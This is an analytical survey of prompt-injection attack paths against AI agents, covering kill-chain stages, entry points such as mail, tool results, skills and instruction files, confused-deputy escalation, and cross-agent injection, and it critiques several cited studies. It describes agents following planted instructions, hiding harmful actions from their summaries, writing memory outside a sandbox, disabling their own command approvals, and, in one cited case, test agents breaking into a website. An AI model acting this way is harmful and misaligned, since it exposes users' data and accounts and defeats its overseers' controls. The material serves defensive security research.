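Stage models can use the same term differently. Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean that the model does something it should refuse, though security researchers dispute whether the term fits. Suwansathit and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker gains more power over the computer, for instance by editing the list of approved commands. A team that reports blocking privilege escalation therefore has to say which kind it blocks.

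*The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, divides attacks into only four phases, which follow an agent's cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They test the model on a fraud scenario of their own, which is weak evidence because they could choose a fraud that suits the model.

Grouping an attack's steps into stages can obscure a lot of detail, as EchoLeak shows. Brodt and colleagues divide its seven-step path into four stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective. Initial access covers the first three steps, which bring the email into the context window. Actions on objective covers the gap in the output filter, the browser's request and the Teams service that forwarded it, although Microsoft could have stopped the theft at any of these points.

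### Thirty-six attacks, counted by stage

Brodt and colleagues offer the most evidence for their model. They collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and tabulated the stages each attack went through. They define the stages and work through the two cases in the appendix, but they don't say how they chose the 36 attacks or how they decided which stages to assign when that was unclear.

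Their paper gives two figures for attacks that cross four or more stages, at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. Both are correct as lower bounds, but the table lists 22 such attacks, of which 13 cross four stages, nine cross five and none cross more. The 15 may be the subtotal for 2025 and January 2026, which it matches.

The count of 22 also depends on some debatable assignments. In nine of the 36 attacks, the only persistence is content that waits for retrieval, such as the EchoLeak email in the employee's mailbox. If this counts as delivering the text to the model rather than as persistence, five attacks drop from four stages to three and the count falls to 17. The table isn't fully consistent about this, since two attacks enter through a GitHub issue (a post about a problem in a software project) but it lists retrieval-dependent persistence for only one of them.

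The privilege escalation entry for EchoLeak is similar. It is "Auto RAG mix", which seems to refer to Copilot automatically retrieving the email together with internal data. That is hardly a jailbreak by the paper's definition. Without these two entries, EchoLeak would have two stages.

Of the attacks that Brodt and colleagues selected, none of the three from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025–26. They conclude that prompt injection has evolved into multistep attacks, which is plausible because later products had more permissions and more tools to abuse. But they selected prominent attacks, and a simple injection that made news in 2023 would probably not have done so in 2025. The figures show that longer attacks are possible on real products, but they are weak evidence of how common those attacks are.

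Many of the 36 are also demonstrations by researchers, and the table has no column that separates these from attacks by criminals. One attack that caused a real loss crossed only three stages. In November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

A higher stage count doesn't mean a worse attack. Two demonstrations, against Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin, ended with ordinary remote-control malware on the machine. The paper gives each three stages, because it counts persistence and command and control only when they work through prompts. It gives four to a theft of messages from private Slack channels.

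### Skipped, merged and repeated stages

Most stages in the AI versions are optional, unlike the phases of the intrusion kill chain. Only initial access and actions on objective appear in all 36 attacks. Reconnaissance appears in one, and command and control in two. If ChatGPT could not save memories, the attack that fetches commands from GitHub would fail, but an injection that steals data within a single conversation would still work.

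Suwansathit and colleagues describe an attack that skips half the stages in their model. An attacker uploaded a malicious skill, an add-on with written instructions for the agent, to OpenClaw's public registry. The skill was presented as a source of financial data, and its instructions required the user to install another program first. The agent passed this on, and a user who complied would have run the attacker's program themselves. The attack goes from initial access through context manipulation to impact. The agent runs no command for the attacker, who also doesn't need to steal a token or get around the list of approved commands.

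Stages can also merge, as when one planted sentence both enters the context window and overrides the operator's rules. They can also repeat. In a demonstration called Morris II, instructions in a malicious email make an email assistant copy them into outgoing mail, so the attack starts again from initial access in the next mailbox. Because each mailbox may have different protections, the attack path needs a separate entry for each one, even though a list of stages includes initial access only once.

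Sorting defences by attack stage can still reveal gaps. Brodt and colleagues did this for published defences and found much work on injection and jailbreaking, but only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. The shortage for lateral movement looks the most serious, since 11 of the 36 attacks they examined involve it.

Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they call their model "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This defends the stages well as a checklist. For example, an analyst who has modelled a theft within one conversation may read "persistence", check what the assistant remembers, and find a second path. The defence works less well for the count of 22 attacks, because counting stages requires fairly rigid boundaries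 between them.

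## Entry points: what an attacker can control

Every attack path that starts with an outside attacker needs a channel that brings in something from that attacker. Such a channel is an entry point if it meets two conditions:

1. The attacker can choose the content or request that passes through it.
2. The content or request reaches a component that may act on it.

In EchoLeak, the employee's mailbox was an entry point because any stranger could write to it and Copilot could retrieve what they wrote. A page on the company's internal website would not be an entry point for a stranger, because Copilot can read it but a stranger can't edit it. A quarantine folder that Copilot never searches would not be one either, even though a stranger's email can end up there.

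An internal page becomes an entry point if the attacker is an employee who can edit it. Dehghantanha sorts attackers by what they can reach: outsiders who use the system like anyone else, people who supply content it may read, people who tamper with its components, insiders, and people who have taken over a service it relies on. The analyst therefore has to choose the attacker before listing the entry points.

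A system's attack surface is the set of all its entry points. An entry point differs from a vulnerability because it may work exactly as designed. For example, a mailbox that accepts mail from strangers has no flaw, and few people would want one that refused it. Developers can usually fix a vulnerability without taking anything away from users, but closing an entry point often means removing something people use.

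The record's attacker field must also allow for the agent itself to be the attacker. This is because in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The security company HiddenLayer has since analysed the intrusion. Such a path may have no entry point, in which case its starting state is whatever the agent can already do.

### The kinds of entry point

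The table gives the typical case for each kind of channel. A particular product can differ.

| Channel | Who can write to it | How long the content lasts | Whose session reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The user | The conversation | The user's own |
| Web pages and mail | Anyone who can publish a page or send a message | Until someone deletes it | Anyone whose agent retrieves it |
| Shared documents and records | People with editing rights, and outsiders if a public form feeds the records | Until someone deletes it | Any colleague whose agent opens it |
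| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Until the publisher changes it | Everyone who has connected the tool |
| Tool results | The tool's operator, and anyone who can write to the data it returns | The session, though the data behind it may last longer | Whoever's agent calls the tool |
| Project instruction files | Anyone who can put a file in the folder | Until someone deletes it | Every session that starts in the folder |
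| Packages and skills | The publisher, or whoever takes over the name | Until someone removes or updates it | Every session that loads it |
| Stored memory | The agent, sometimes because of text it has read | Until someone deletes it | The same user's later sessions |
| Messages from other agents | Whoever controls or has misled the other agent | Usually the task | The receiving agent's |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects, and the model's supplier | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses the model |

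User input is the easiest channel for an attacker to write to, but it normally reaches only the attacker's own session. Text planted on a web page can reach many strangers' agents and stays up until someone removes it. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Planted text is still rare across the web, but an attacker can put it where a particular agent is likely to look.

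Shared records that look internal can contain text written by outsiders. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes ForcedLeak, an attack that began with a public web form whose entries went into a company's Salesforce customer database. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process a new entry, the agent followed the attacker's instructions in it, looked up sensitive records and sent them out through an image URL. Checking only who can log in to the database would have missed this entry point, so an analyst has to check who can fill each field.

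An attacker can also control text in the results that tools return. For example, Sentry collects error reports from software, and coding agents can read them. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack in which someone submits a fake report with a command in its "Resolution" section, laid out like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved issues, the agent runs the command. The security firm Tenet reports that this worked in 85% of its own tests.

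One user request can open several entry points at once. An agent fixing a problem from a GitHub issue may read the issue, its comments, linked PDFs and outside websites. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a test in which Concordia University researchers wrote 696 malicious variants of six issues from two real software projects. The attacks had a success rate of 79%.

Models should ignore instructions that come through most of these channels. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, AI companies say that web pages, tool results, messages from other agents and automatically saved memories should have no authority. But models don't always follow these rules, which is enough to meet the second condition.

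#### Tools, packages and skills

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Programs that offer tools this way are called MCP servers. Skills can include written instructions and code for the agent to run, as ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* explains. A developer who installs a server or skill lets its publisher supply text that the agent will read.

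How often this text changes depends on the format. According to a Noma Security analysis reported in Help Net Security's article on MCP servers, skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. An MCP server set to the latest version fetches that version every time the agent loads it. A publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can therefore add an instruction after a company has reviewed the tool.

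An attacker can sometimes control what an AI agent installs by registering an unclaimed package name. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined documentation that websites provide for AI agents and found that, on 120 of 6,214 domains, it pointed to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of these names and uploaded packages that would contact them when installed. In less than an hour, they received a connection from inside a Fortune 500 company, and later from a few dozen more. Anyone who registered those names could control what the documentation led to, even though the website's owner had written it. The "who can write" column therefore has to include anyone who could gain ownership of the channel.

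Security vendor Ox Security surveyed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Its report, *Plug and Pray*, covers MCP servers, skills, and packages from the public registries npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found that 22% of the MCP servers it flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious text in what a tool presents to the agent), and 16% contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out.

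The percentages for MCP servers are shares of the servers Ox flagged, not of all those it surveyed, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged. They help describe suspicious servers, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a developer is to download one. Ox also has a commercial interest in concluding that older security methods miss these attacks. The contrast between code and instructions is still useful, because a scanner that looks only for harmful code would pass a skill that contains only text.

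Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also reports that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code, and that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. The last figure presumably refers only to the malicious servers. If so, Noma's worry about harmless servers turning malicious through updates would apply to a minority of them, although Ox may not have seen every server's earliest version.

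#### Channels that attackers reach indirectly

An outside attacker can rarely write directly to an agent's memory. In the ChatGPT attack that fetches commands from GitHub, the web page was the entry point, and saving the memory was a later step. Messages between agents are also usually a later step, unless the attacker runs one of the agents or can post to a channel where nobody checks the sender.

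An instruction file can also be a later step in an attack. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which researchers wrote a malicious library for a Go project. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it created a file instructing Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. The library was the entry point, and its author could already run code in the project. OpenAI therefore concluded that the attack added little to the usual risk of a compromised library. That seems right about the attacker's access, but the instruction file also gave the attacker a way to make the agent hide the change.

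Attackers can also plant an attack in project files. Google Cloud describes a folder named "coding-challenge" containing a settings file that a code editor reads when a user opens the folder. An analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it already tracked.

#### Training data

Attacks through training data last longest and reach the most people. Dehghantanha considers attackers who plant hidden behaviour in a model during training or tamper with a model before a company installs it. These attackers have to act well before the harm occurs, and they usually cannot know who will use the model or what permissions it will have.

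A case without an attacker suggests that training data can keep influencing agents after it goes out of date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on a Glow Labs study of sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested outdated MCP servers. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to take the server's name from its training data. Glow Labs selected sessions that involved an outdated server, so the 98% doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. In one case, an agent looked up the package, found that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user, which suggests that an instruction to check first would not always help.

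### How often models follow planted text

The second condition requires only that a component *may* act on the content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often language models did so in a large public competition. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with support from AI developers and government institutes, and the results came out in March 2026.

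The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each one, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant wrote text that the agent would read next. In one, a user wants to know about urgent emails. The participant controls one marketing email and has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

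An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this. In 32 scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. The other nine scenarios used only one of these checks. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded in only 4.8% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. The success rate was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

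The study also groups the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was to make the planted text look like the model's own earlier reasoning (4.3%), followed by telling the model to stop checking for problems (4.1%) and offering rewards or threatening punishments (4.0%). These rates are not far above the overall average, so the strategy alone is a weak predictor of whether an attack will succeed. The ranking also depends on which models and scenarios participants chose to attack.

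However, a single template could work across many scenarios and models. One presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, and near-identical versions of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

#### What the rates mean for an attack path

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. The organisers also asked for additional filters to be turned off, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering.

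The percentages, though, make the models look safer than they would be against a patient attacker, partly because they count every draft. An attacker who can test drafts in private needs to send only the one that works. Successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Second, requiring the attack to be hidden excludes many cases in which the model obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the requirement to hide the attack in the final reply. For a path that ends in data theft, the 16% figure is more relevant, because the data are gone even if the agent mentions the theft afterwards.

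The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a web page would do best to develop the attack against a strong one.

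The competition's models date from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two additions, followed 16% of the reused attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can be much harder to fool, though they are not immune. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* presents a working attack on coding agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to search software for vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News (2026), a README recommended running a script that supposedly checked the project's security, and when the agent ran it, the script started the attacker's program. This shows that the path exists on later models, but a proof of concept doesn't give a success rate.

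### A file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions when they start in a project folder. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use the file to explain, for example, how to test the code or which tools to use. The company Forever Security published a report on 22 October 2026 about a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

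Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but led a coding agent to try to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

The first condition is that an attacker can choose what is in the folder. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that a web page can save a file there without a click, and that Chrome, Edge and Firefox don't ask where to put each download. The news site BleepingComputer checked this with a harmless file. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* adds that the result depends on the browser and its settings. It is not known how the file reached the customer's computer. The researchers assume that a browser downloaded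 it from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The record should therefore mark the silent download as demonstrated, but not as the established cause of this incident.

The second condition is that someone starts a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Codex follows the file only if it also trusts the folder, which it does once the user has worked there. About half of Forever's customers run agents in that folder at least sometimes, and the company counted more than 1,300 such sessions for Claude Code alone. These customers may not be typical, but the habit is clearly not rare.

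The Downloads folder is an entry point for these users, but not for someone who only starts agents in a project folder, even if the browser, agent and planted file are the same. The definition should work this way because it applies to a system as people use it, not to a product in general.

OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the risk from an attacker's instruction file, even though the file can work without a vulnerability in the agent. Forever's researchers argue that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that obeys its instruction file is doing its job. But OpenAI could, for example, have Codex ignore instruction files in Downloads, with little disruption to people who keep their projects elsewhere.

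#### The success rates and their conditions

The reported rates refer to different events:

| Agent | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The agent ran the program named in the file | Over 90% |
| Claude Code | The agent changed a setting so that its requests went to the attacker's server | About 50% |
| Claude Code | The attacker's code ran within the same session | About 20% |

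Most of the Codex tests used a harmless program that opens a calculator. The researchers ran the malicious package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file was fairly long, at 13 kilobytes, and dull in tone, which helped because Codex refused short requests to install a package.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file that presented the change of setting as a company's internal gateway. After the change, each request sent the user's login token to the attacker's server. The researchers could use the token to take over the account without running any code. Mynavi News and Clubic apply the 50% figure to later parts of this attack, but the table follows Help Net Security because its account separates the stages most clearly.

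The settings that Codex changes apply to the whole computer, so every later session in any project runs the attacker's command, even after the user deletes AGENTS.md. An agent could also download the file without a person visiting the malicious page, since about a quarter of the agent sessions in Forever's data open a browser.

Much of the gap between the rate of over 90% for Codex and the competition's results, where no model exceeded 8.5%, may come from what counts as an attempt. The competition's figure includes participants' failed drafts, whereas Forever repeatedly tested a finished attack. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model and reran them on the same model, at least half worked again. This rerun rate is the more suitable comparison for an entry point where the attacker can prepare the text in advance. An analyst who used the competition's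 0.5% or 8.5% for that step would probably underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

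## Trust boundaries and escalation actions

Text that an attacker plants in an email or on a web page has no permissions of its own, so it has to cross a trust boundary to a component that has them. A crossing that lets the attacker do something they couldn't do before is an escalation action.

### Breaking a boundary and leveraging one

An attacker can cross a trust boundary by breaking it, which means defeating its check, or by leveraging it, which means sending a request that the far side accepts because it trusts the sender. In EchoLeak, the attacker broke two boundaries by getting an email past the injection classifier and an image address past the output filter. The attacker leveraged a third when the browser loaded an image from Teams, which was on the list of approved domains.

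A browser attack from July 2026 relies on leveraging alone, without defeating any check. Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a browser, and the user can start any of its nine built-in tasks with a click. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found the extension never checks whether the click is real. Another extension can forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

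Developers can fix a check that failed, for instance by updating a filter to recognise another way of writing links. If the attacker instead exploited the system's trust in a sender, developers have to add a check or limit what that sender may request, and either change can get in the way of legitimate use.

Prompt injection usually involves both defeating a check and exploiting trust. A successful injection defeats the model's training to ignore instructions in retrieved text, which is a rather unreliable check. The tool call that follows exploits trust. For example, a mail server sends the message because the request comes from the user's own assistant with a valid login.

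### The confused deputy

An agent in this position is a confused deputy, a program induced to use its rights for somebody who lacks them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give an example from Android phones. An app without permission to read the phone's location gets it through the system settings app, which has permission. They distinguish this case, where only one of the two apps is malicious, from collusion, where two malicious apps pool their permissions.

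Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, work through an invented case with two agents:

1. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads an email that contains a request for a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the task was read-only.
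4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service confirms that the credential is genuine and pays.

The payment service can identify the program that is calling, but it cannot tell that the request originated in a stranger's email.

Surapani and colleagues name three differences between agents and older confused deputies: an agent's compliance is probabilistic; the rights involved are spread across users, operators, agents and services; and the attacker's request arrives inside ordinary content. The last difference probably helps attackers most, because anyone can send an email for an agent to read, whereas an attacker targeting a phone first has to get an app installed.

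### The least trusted input

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler, a technical director at the security company NCC Group, proposed that we can trust a model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". The talk illustrates this with a shopping assistant that can also look up the weather. A user asks for the forecast, and the weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a certain book 100 times. While this reply is in the context window, an analyst should assume that the weather service can use the assistant's purchasing tool.

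Brauchler concludes that a model exposed to untrusted data should not be able to read or change anything sensitive. Taken literally, this seems to rule out any assistant that must read mail. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so the first email would expose the assistant to untrusted data, and it would then have to stop reading because the mailbox itself is sensitive.

The solution is to apply the rule to each context window instead of to the whole product. In Brauchler's design, one model sees the user's request and has the powerful tools, but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no powerful tools. The program passes results between them and shows the first model only a placeholder.

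Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's mail to be sent to her manager. The first model takes the manager's address from her request and prepares a message with a placeholder for the summary. The second model writes the summary, and the program inserts it into the message. An injection in one email could distort the summary or add private details from another email, but it couldn't change the recipient. A stricter design would also summarise each email in a separate model call, so that no email could affect the summary of another.

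The design is harder to apply when the action depends on what the emails say. If the user wants to reply to the supplier who quoted the lowest price, the second model has to influence who gets the reply. Brauchler would let it return only restricted kinds of data, such as a number or a choice from a list. A supplier on the list could still lie about the price, but nobody could add a new address. But if the user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the email has to determine the action, and separating the models no longer helps. The designer then has to limit the possible actions in advance or ask the user to confirm each one.

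The rule is therefore too strict for whole products, but it works well for single model calls. Surapani and colleagues consider training against injections a useful first filter, but like Dehghantanha, they want a separate program to check each tool call.

### Six escalation actions

Once a model follows planted text, the attacker can gain further powers in several ways. Most of the examples here come from *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which demonstrates working attacks on 12 agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code.

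The planted text can gain a higher role in the context window. A role is a label that marks how much priority the model should give a passage. OpenAI's roles, from highest to lowest, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A stranger's text normally belongs in the tool role. But when Claude Code starts in a project, it loads the five latest commit messages, the notes developers attach to their changes, into the system role, so an outside contributor can put an instruction there by writing it in a commit message. In the demonstration, GitHub's default view cut off the message just before the malicious part.

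The attacker can also get the agent to call a more powerful tool. Ji and colleagues tested an agent for a smart home in which guests may leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. They combined the owner's request to read the messages with a guest's instruction to open the door. The attack worked even though the model had been specially trained to resist injections, but they don't report how often it worked.

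A third action is to obtain a credential, such as a password or a login token, which the attacker can then use without the agent. In Forever Security's test with a file in the Downloads folder, Claude Code changed a setting and then sent the user's token to the attacker's server.

An attacker can make their influence last by getting an agent to write to its memory. Li and colleagues describe a user who checks the instruction files in the obvious folders of an unfamiliar project, then runs Google's Gemini CLI in a sandbox to examine it. The agent also loads an instruction file hidden deep in the project. Following that file, it saves an instruction to the memory it uses for all of the user's projects. The memory tool can write outside the sandbox, so the saved instruction remains after the user deletes the project.

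An attacker can escalate by making an agent change its own settings. In one demonstration, a software maintainer uses Cline, an open-source coding agent, to read a GitHub issue. He lets it read and edit files but not run commands, and tells it to print any injection it finds instead of following it. The model recognises the injection and prints it. However, Cline finds tool calls by searching the model's text, and the attacker has written the injection in the format of a tool call. Cline therefore carries it out and edits its own settings so that future commands need no approval. The defence would have passed a test that checked only whether the model recognised the injection.

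The sixth action is to instruct another agent. One developer in the study uses Claude Code and Aider. Aider can watch a project's files for specially marked comments and treat them as instructions. A malicious commit message gets Claude Code to add such a comment to a file, supposedly as a formatting rule. Aider then changes Claude Code's settings to allow more commands. Claude Code normally asks the user before changing its own settings, but the attacker avoids this prompt by using Aider to make the change.

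One attack can combine several of these actions, as the last example does. An analyst should record each as a separate step, because each has its own preconditions and a developer could block it separately.

### Definitions of escalation

Researchers disagree about what counts as escalation. To compare their definitions, suppose Maria is allowed to email a contract to anyone. She asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send him the contract, and the assistant sends it.

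Brodt and colleagues, who proposed the promptware kill chain, use "escalation" to mean getting the model to do something it should refuse. Mailing a file is an ordinary task, so there may be no refusal to bypass. If obeying instructions from an email counted as something the model should refuse, nearly every successful indirect injection would be escalation.

Ji and colleagues define escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. Summarizing a contract doesn't require sending it, so sending it is escalation. The definition also covers the details of an action. If Maria had asked the assistant to send the contract to her accountant and the stranger had changed the address, that would also be escalation.

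The minimal set has two weaknesses. Nobody can list it reliably in advance, which the paper acknowledges by calling it "oracle-defined". It also differs from the set of actions the user is authorised to take. If a guest asks the smart home to open the front door, opening it is necessary for the request, so it isn't escalation under the definition, even though the guest isn't authorised to open the door.

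Surapani and colleagues distinguish confused deputy failures from privilege escalation. In a confused deputy failure, someone induces a program to use legitimate authority for an unauthorised party. In privilege escalation, authority grows as it passes from the user to the agent and its tools, when it should shrink. Maria's case is a confused deputy failure. Whether it is also privilege escalation depends on what she delegated. The assistant's authority grew if she had only allowed it to read, but not if she had given it full control of her mail, though the stranger got the contract either way.

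The table adds two cases, an agent that opens an unnecessary folder by mistake and the guest at the door.

| Definition of escalation | Stranger gets the contract | Agent opens a folder by mistake | Guest has the door opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does what it should refuse (Brodt and colleagues) | Unclear | No | If the model's rules forbid it |
| The request doesn't require the action (Ji and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
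| The program acts for an unauthorised party (Surapani and colleagues on the confused deputy) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authority grows when passed on (Surapani and colleagues on privilege escalation) | Depends on the delegation | Depends on the delegation | Yes |
| The attacker can cause something new (the attack path record) | Yes | No | Yes |

Ji and colleagues avoid the folder problem by assuming that agents take unnecessary actions only when an attacker prompts them. This assumption is reasonable for a study of attacks, but a monitoring program built on the definition would also have to handle unnecessary actions that are harmless.

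The confused deputy wording is the best of the published definitions for tracing attack paths because it requires the analyst to identify who benefits. It leads to the same conclusions here as the definition in the attack path record. An analyst who looked only for bypassed refusals could miss the theft of the contract.

### Context privilege escalation in 12 agent programs

Li and colleagues studied a narrower, countable kind of escalation called context privilege escalation. Each source of text in an agent's context window has a role and a scope. The scope can be a single session, one project, or all of a user's projects. Context privilege escalation occurs when an attacker's text moves from one source to another with a higher role, a wider scope, or both. The stranger's email could cause Maria's contract to be leaked without any such move, since it can influence the agent from the tool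 role in one session.

CORA is a program that uses a language model to read an agent's source code and list the sources the agent loads. It then runs the agent with random strings in those sources to see where each string ends up. CORA confirmed 282 sources, between 15 and 41 per agent. Of these, 183 (65%) enter the system role, so an agent's highest role is not reserved for the developer's instructions.

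CORA next paired each source with every other source that has a higher role or wider scope. This produced 1,761 candidate paths, of which 940 raise only the role, 640 only the scope and 181 both. Each agent has between 2 and 58 candidate paths that raise both, with a median of 7.

CORA tested each candidate path in two runs. In the first, it placed a harmless instruction, such as one to run a "hello world" script, in the lower source and checked whether the agent copied the instruction to the higher one. For the second, it deleted the original and restarted the agent with an unrelated request. The path counted as loaded if the copied instruction reached the context window, and as verified if the agent also followed it.

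| Agent program | Model | Candidate paths | Loaded | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | GPT-5.4 mini | 1,761 | 1,284 (73%) | 1,028 (58%) |
| All 12 | GPT-5.5 | 1,761 | 1,315 (75%) | 1,034 (59%) |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.4 mini | 51 | 49 (96%) | 49 (96%) |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | 51 | 45 (88%) | 38 (75%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 40 (78%) | 40 (78%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 36 (71%) | 31 (61%) |
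| Gemini CLI | GPT-5.4 mini | 102 | 101 (99%) | 73 (72%) |
| Gemini CLI | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 102 (100%) | 65 (64%) |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 102 | 90 (88%) | 65 (64%) |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 82 (80%) | 65 (64%) |

The choice of model made a large difference in Claude Code but a small one in Gemini CLI. Results also varied by agent program. With GPT-5.5, the share of verified paths ranged from 39% in Aider to 78% in Cline. Some paths failed to load because the higher source accepts only short values, or because the agent loads that source only under special conditions, such as when the user has installed a certain plugin.

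Real attacks may succeed less often than these percentages, because a model that runs a harmless script might refuse a harmful command. They may also succeed more often, because a skilled attacker could write better instructions than CORA's simple template. More importantly, CORA itself placed the text in the lower source, and some of these sources are settings files that an outsider normally can't edit. A candidate path is therefore a possible escalation step, and it becomes part of an attack path only if the attacker has an entry point that leads to it.

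The counts are also a poor way to compare agents, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of sources. OpenClaw has 41 confirmed sources and 468 candidate paths, while Claude Code has 15 sources and 51 paths. The developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions meant to reduce the problem.

### Injection between agents

When several agents work together, an injection can also spread through the messages they send each other. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured this in a test system for analysing financial documents. It had six agents: an orchestrator that distributed the work, and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and the final output.

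They tried four kinds of attack through messages, with 50 malicious texts for each:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| An agent's answer contains instructions for the receiving agent | 36% |
| A message imitates the format of a system message | 34% |
| A very long message pushes the receiving agent's own instructions out of its context window | 28% |
| Planted instructions make an agent request work from agents outside the intended route | 26% |

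The average attack success rate is 31%, with 43% for injections in tool results and 19% for text typed by a user. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted scope.

The method favours the attacker because the researchers reworked texts that failed in early rounds, ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest rate among the three. These models date from 2024 and the results come from a single system, so the 31% is evidence that such attacks can work, but not a reliable estimate of how often they would work on a newer system.

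The paper also doesn't specify how much of the attack path its success rates cover. It says the attacker controls only content, but the first attack in its table starts from an already compromised agent. If the 36% covers only the step from that agent to the next, the success rate for the whole path is 36% multiplied by the chance of compromising the first agent. Using the paper's 48% for a poisoned document, that would be about 17%, assuming the two steps are independent.

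Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording their origin cut the average from 31% to 2.8%. This effect is surprisingly large, because signatures stop forgeries but don't stop an agent misled by an injection from sending a harmful message. That message will carry a valid signature, so the receiving agent will trust it. Recording where the content came from may explain most of the improvement, but they didn't test the two measures separately. Their combined result of 4.2% for all defences also needs correcting, because their own figures for the four groups of attacks average about 3.2%.

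### From an issue title to release credentials

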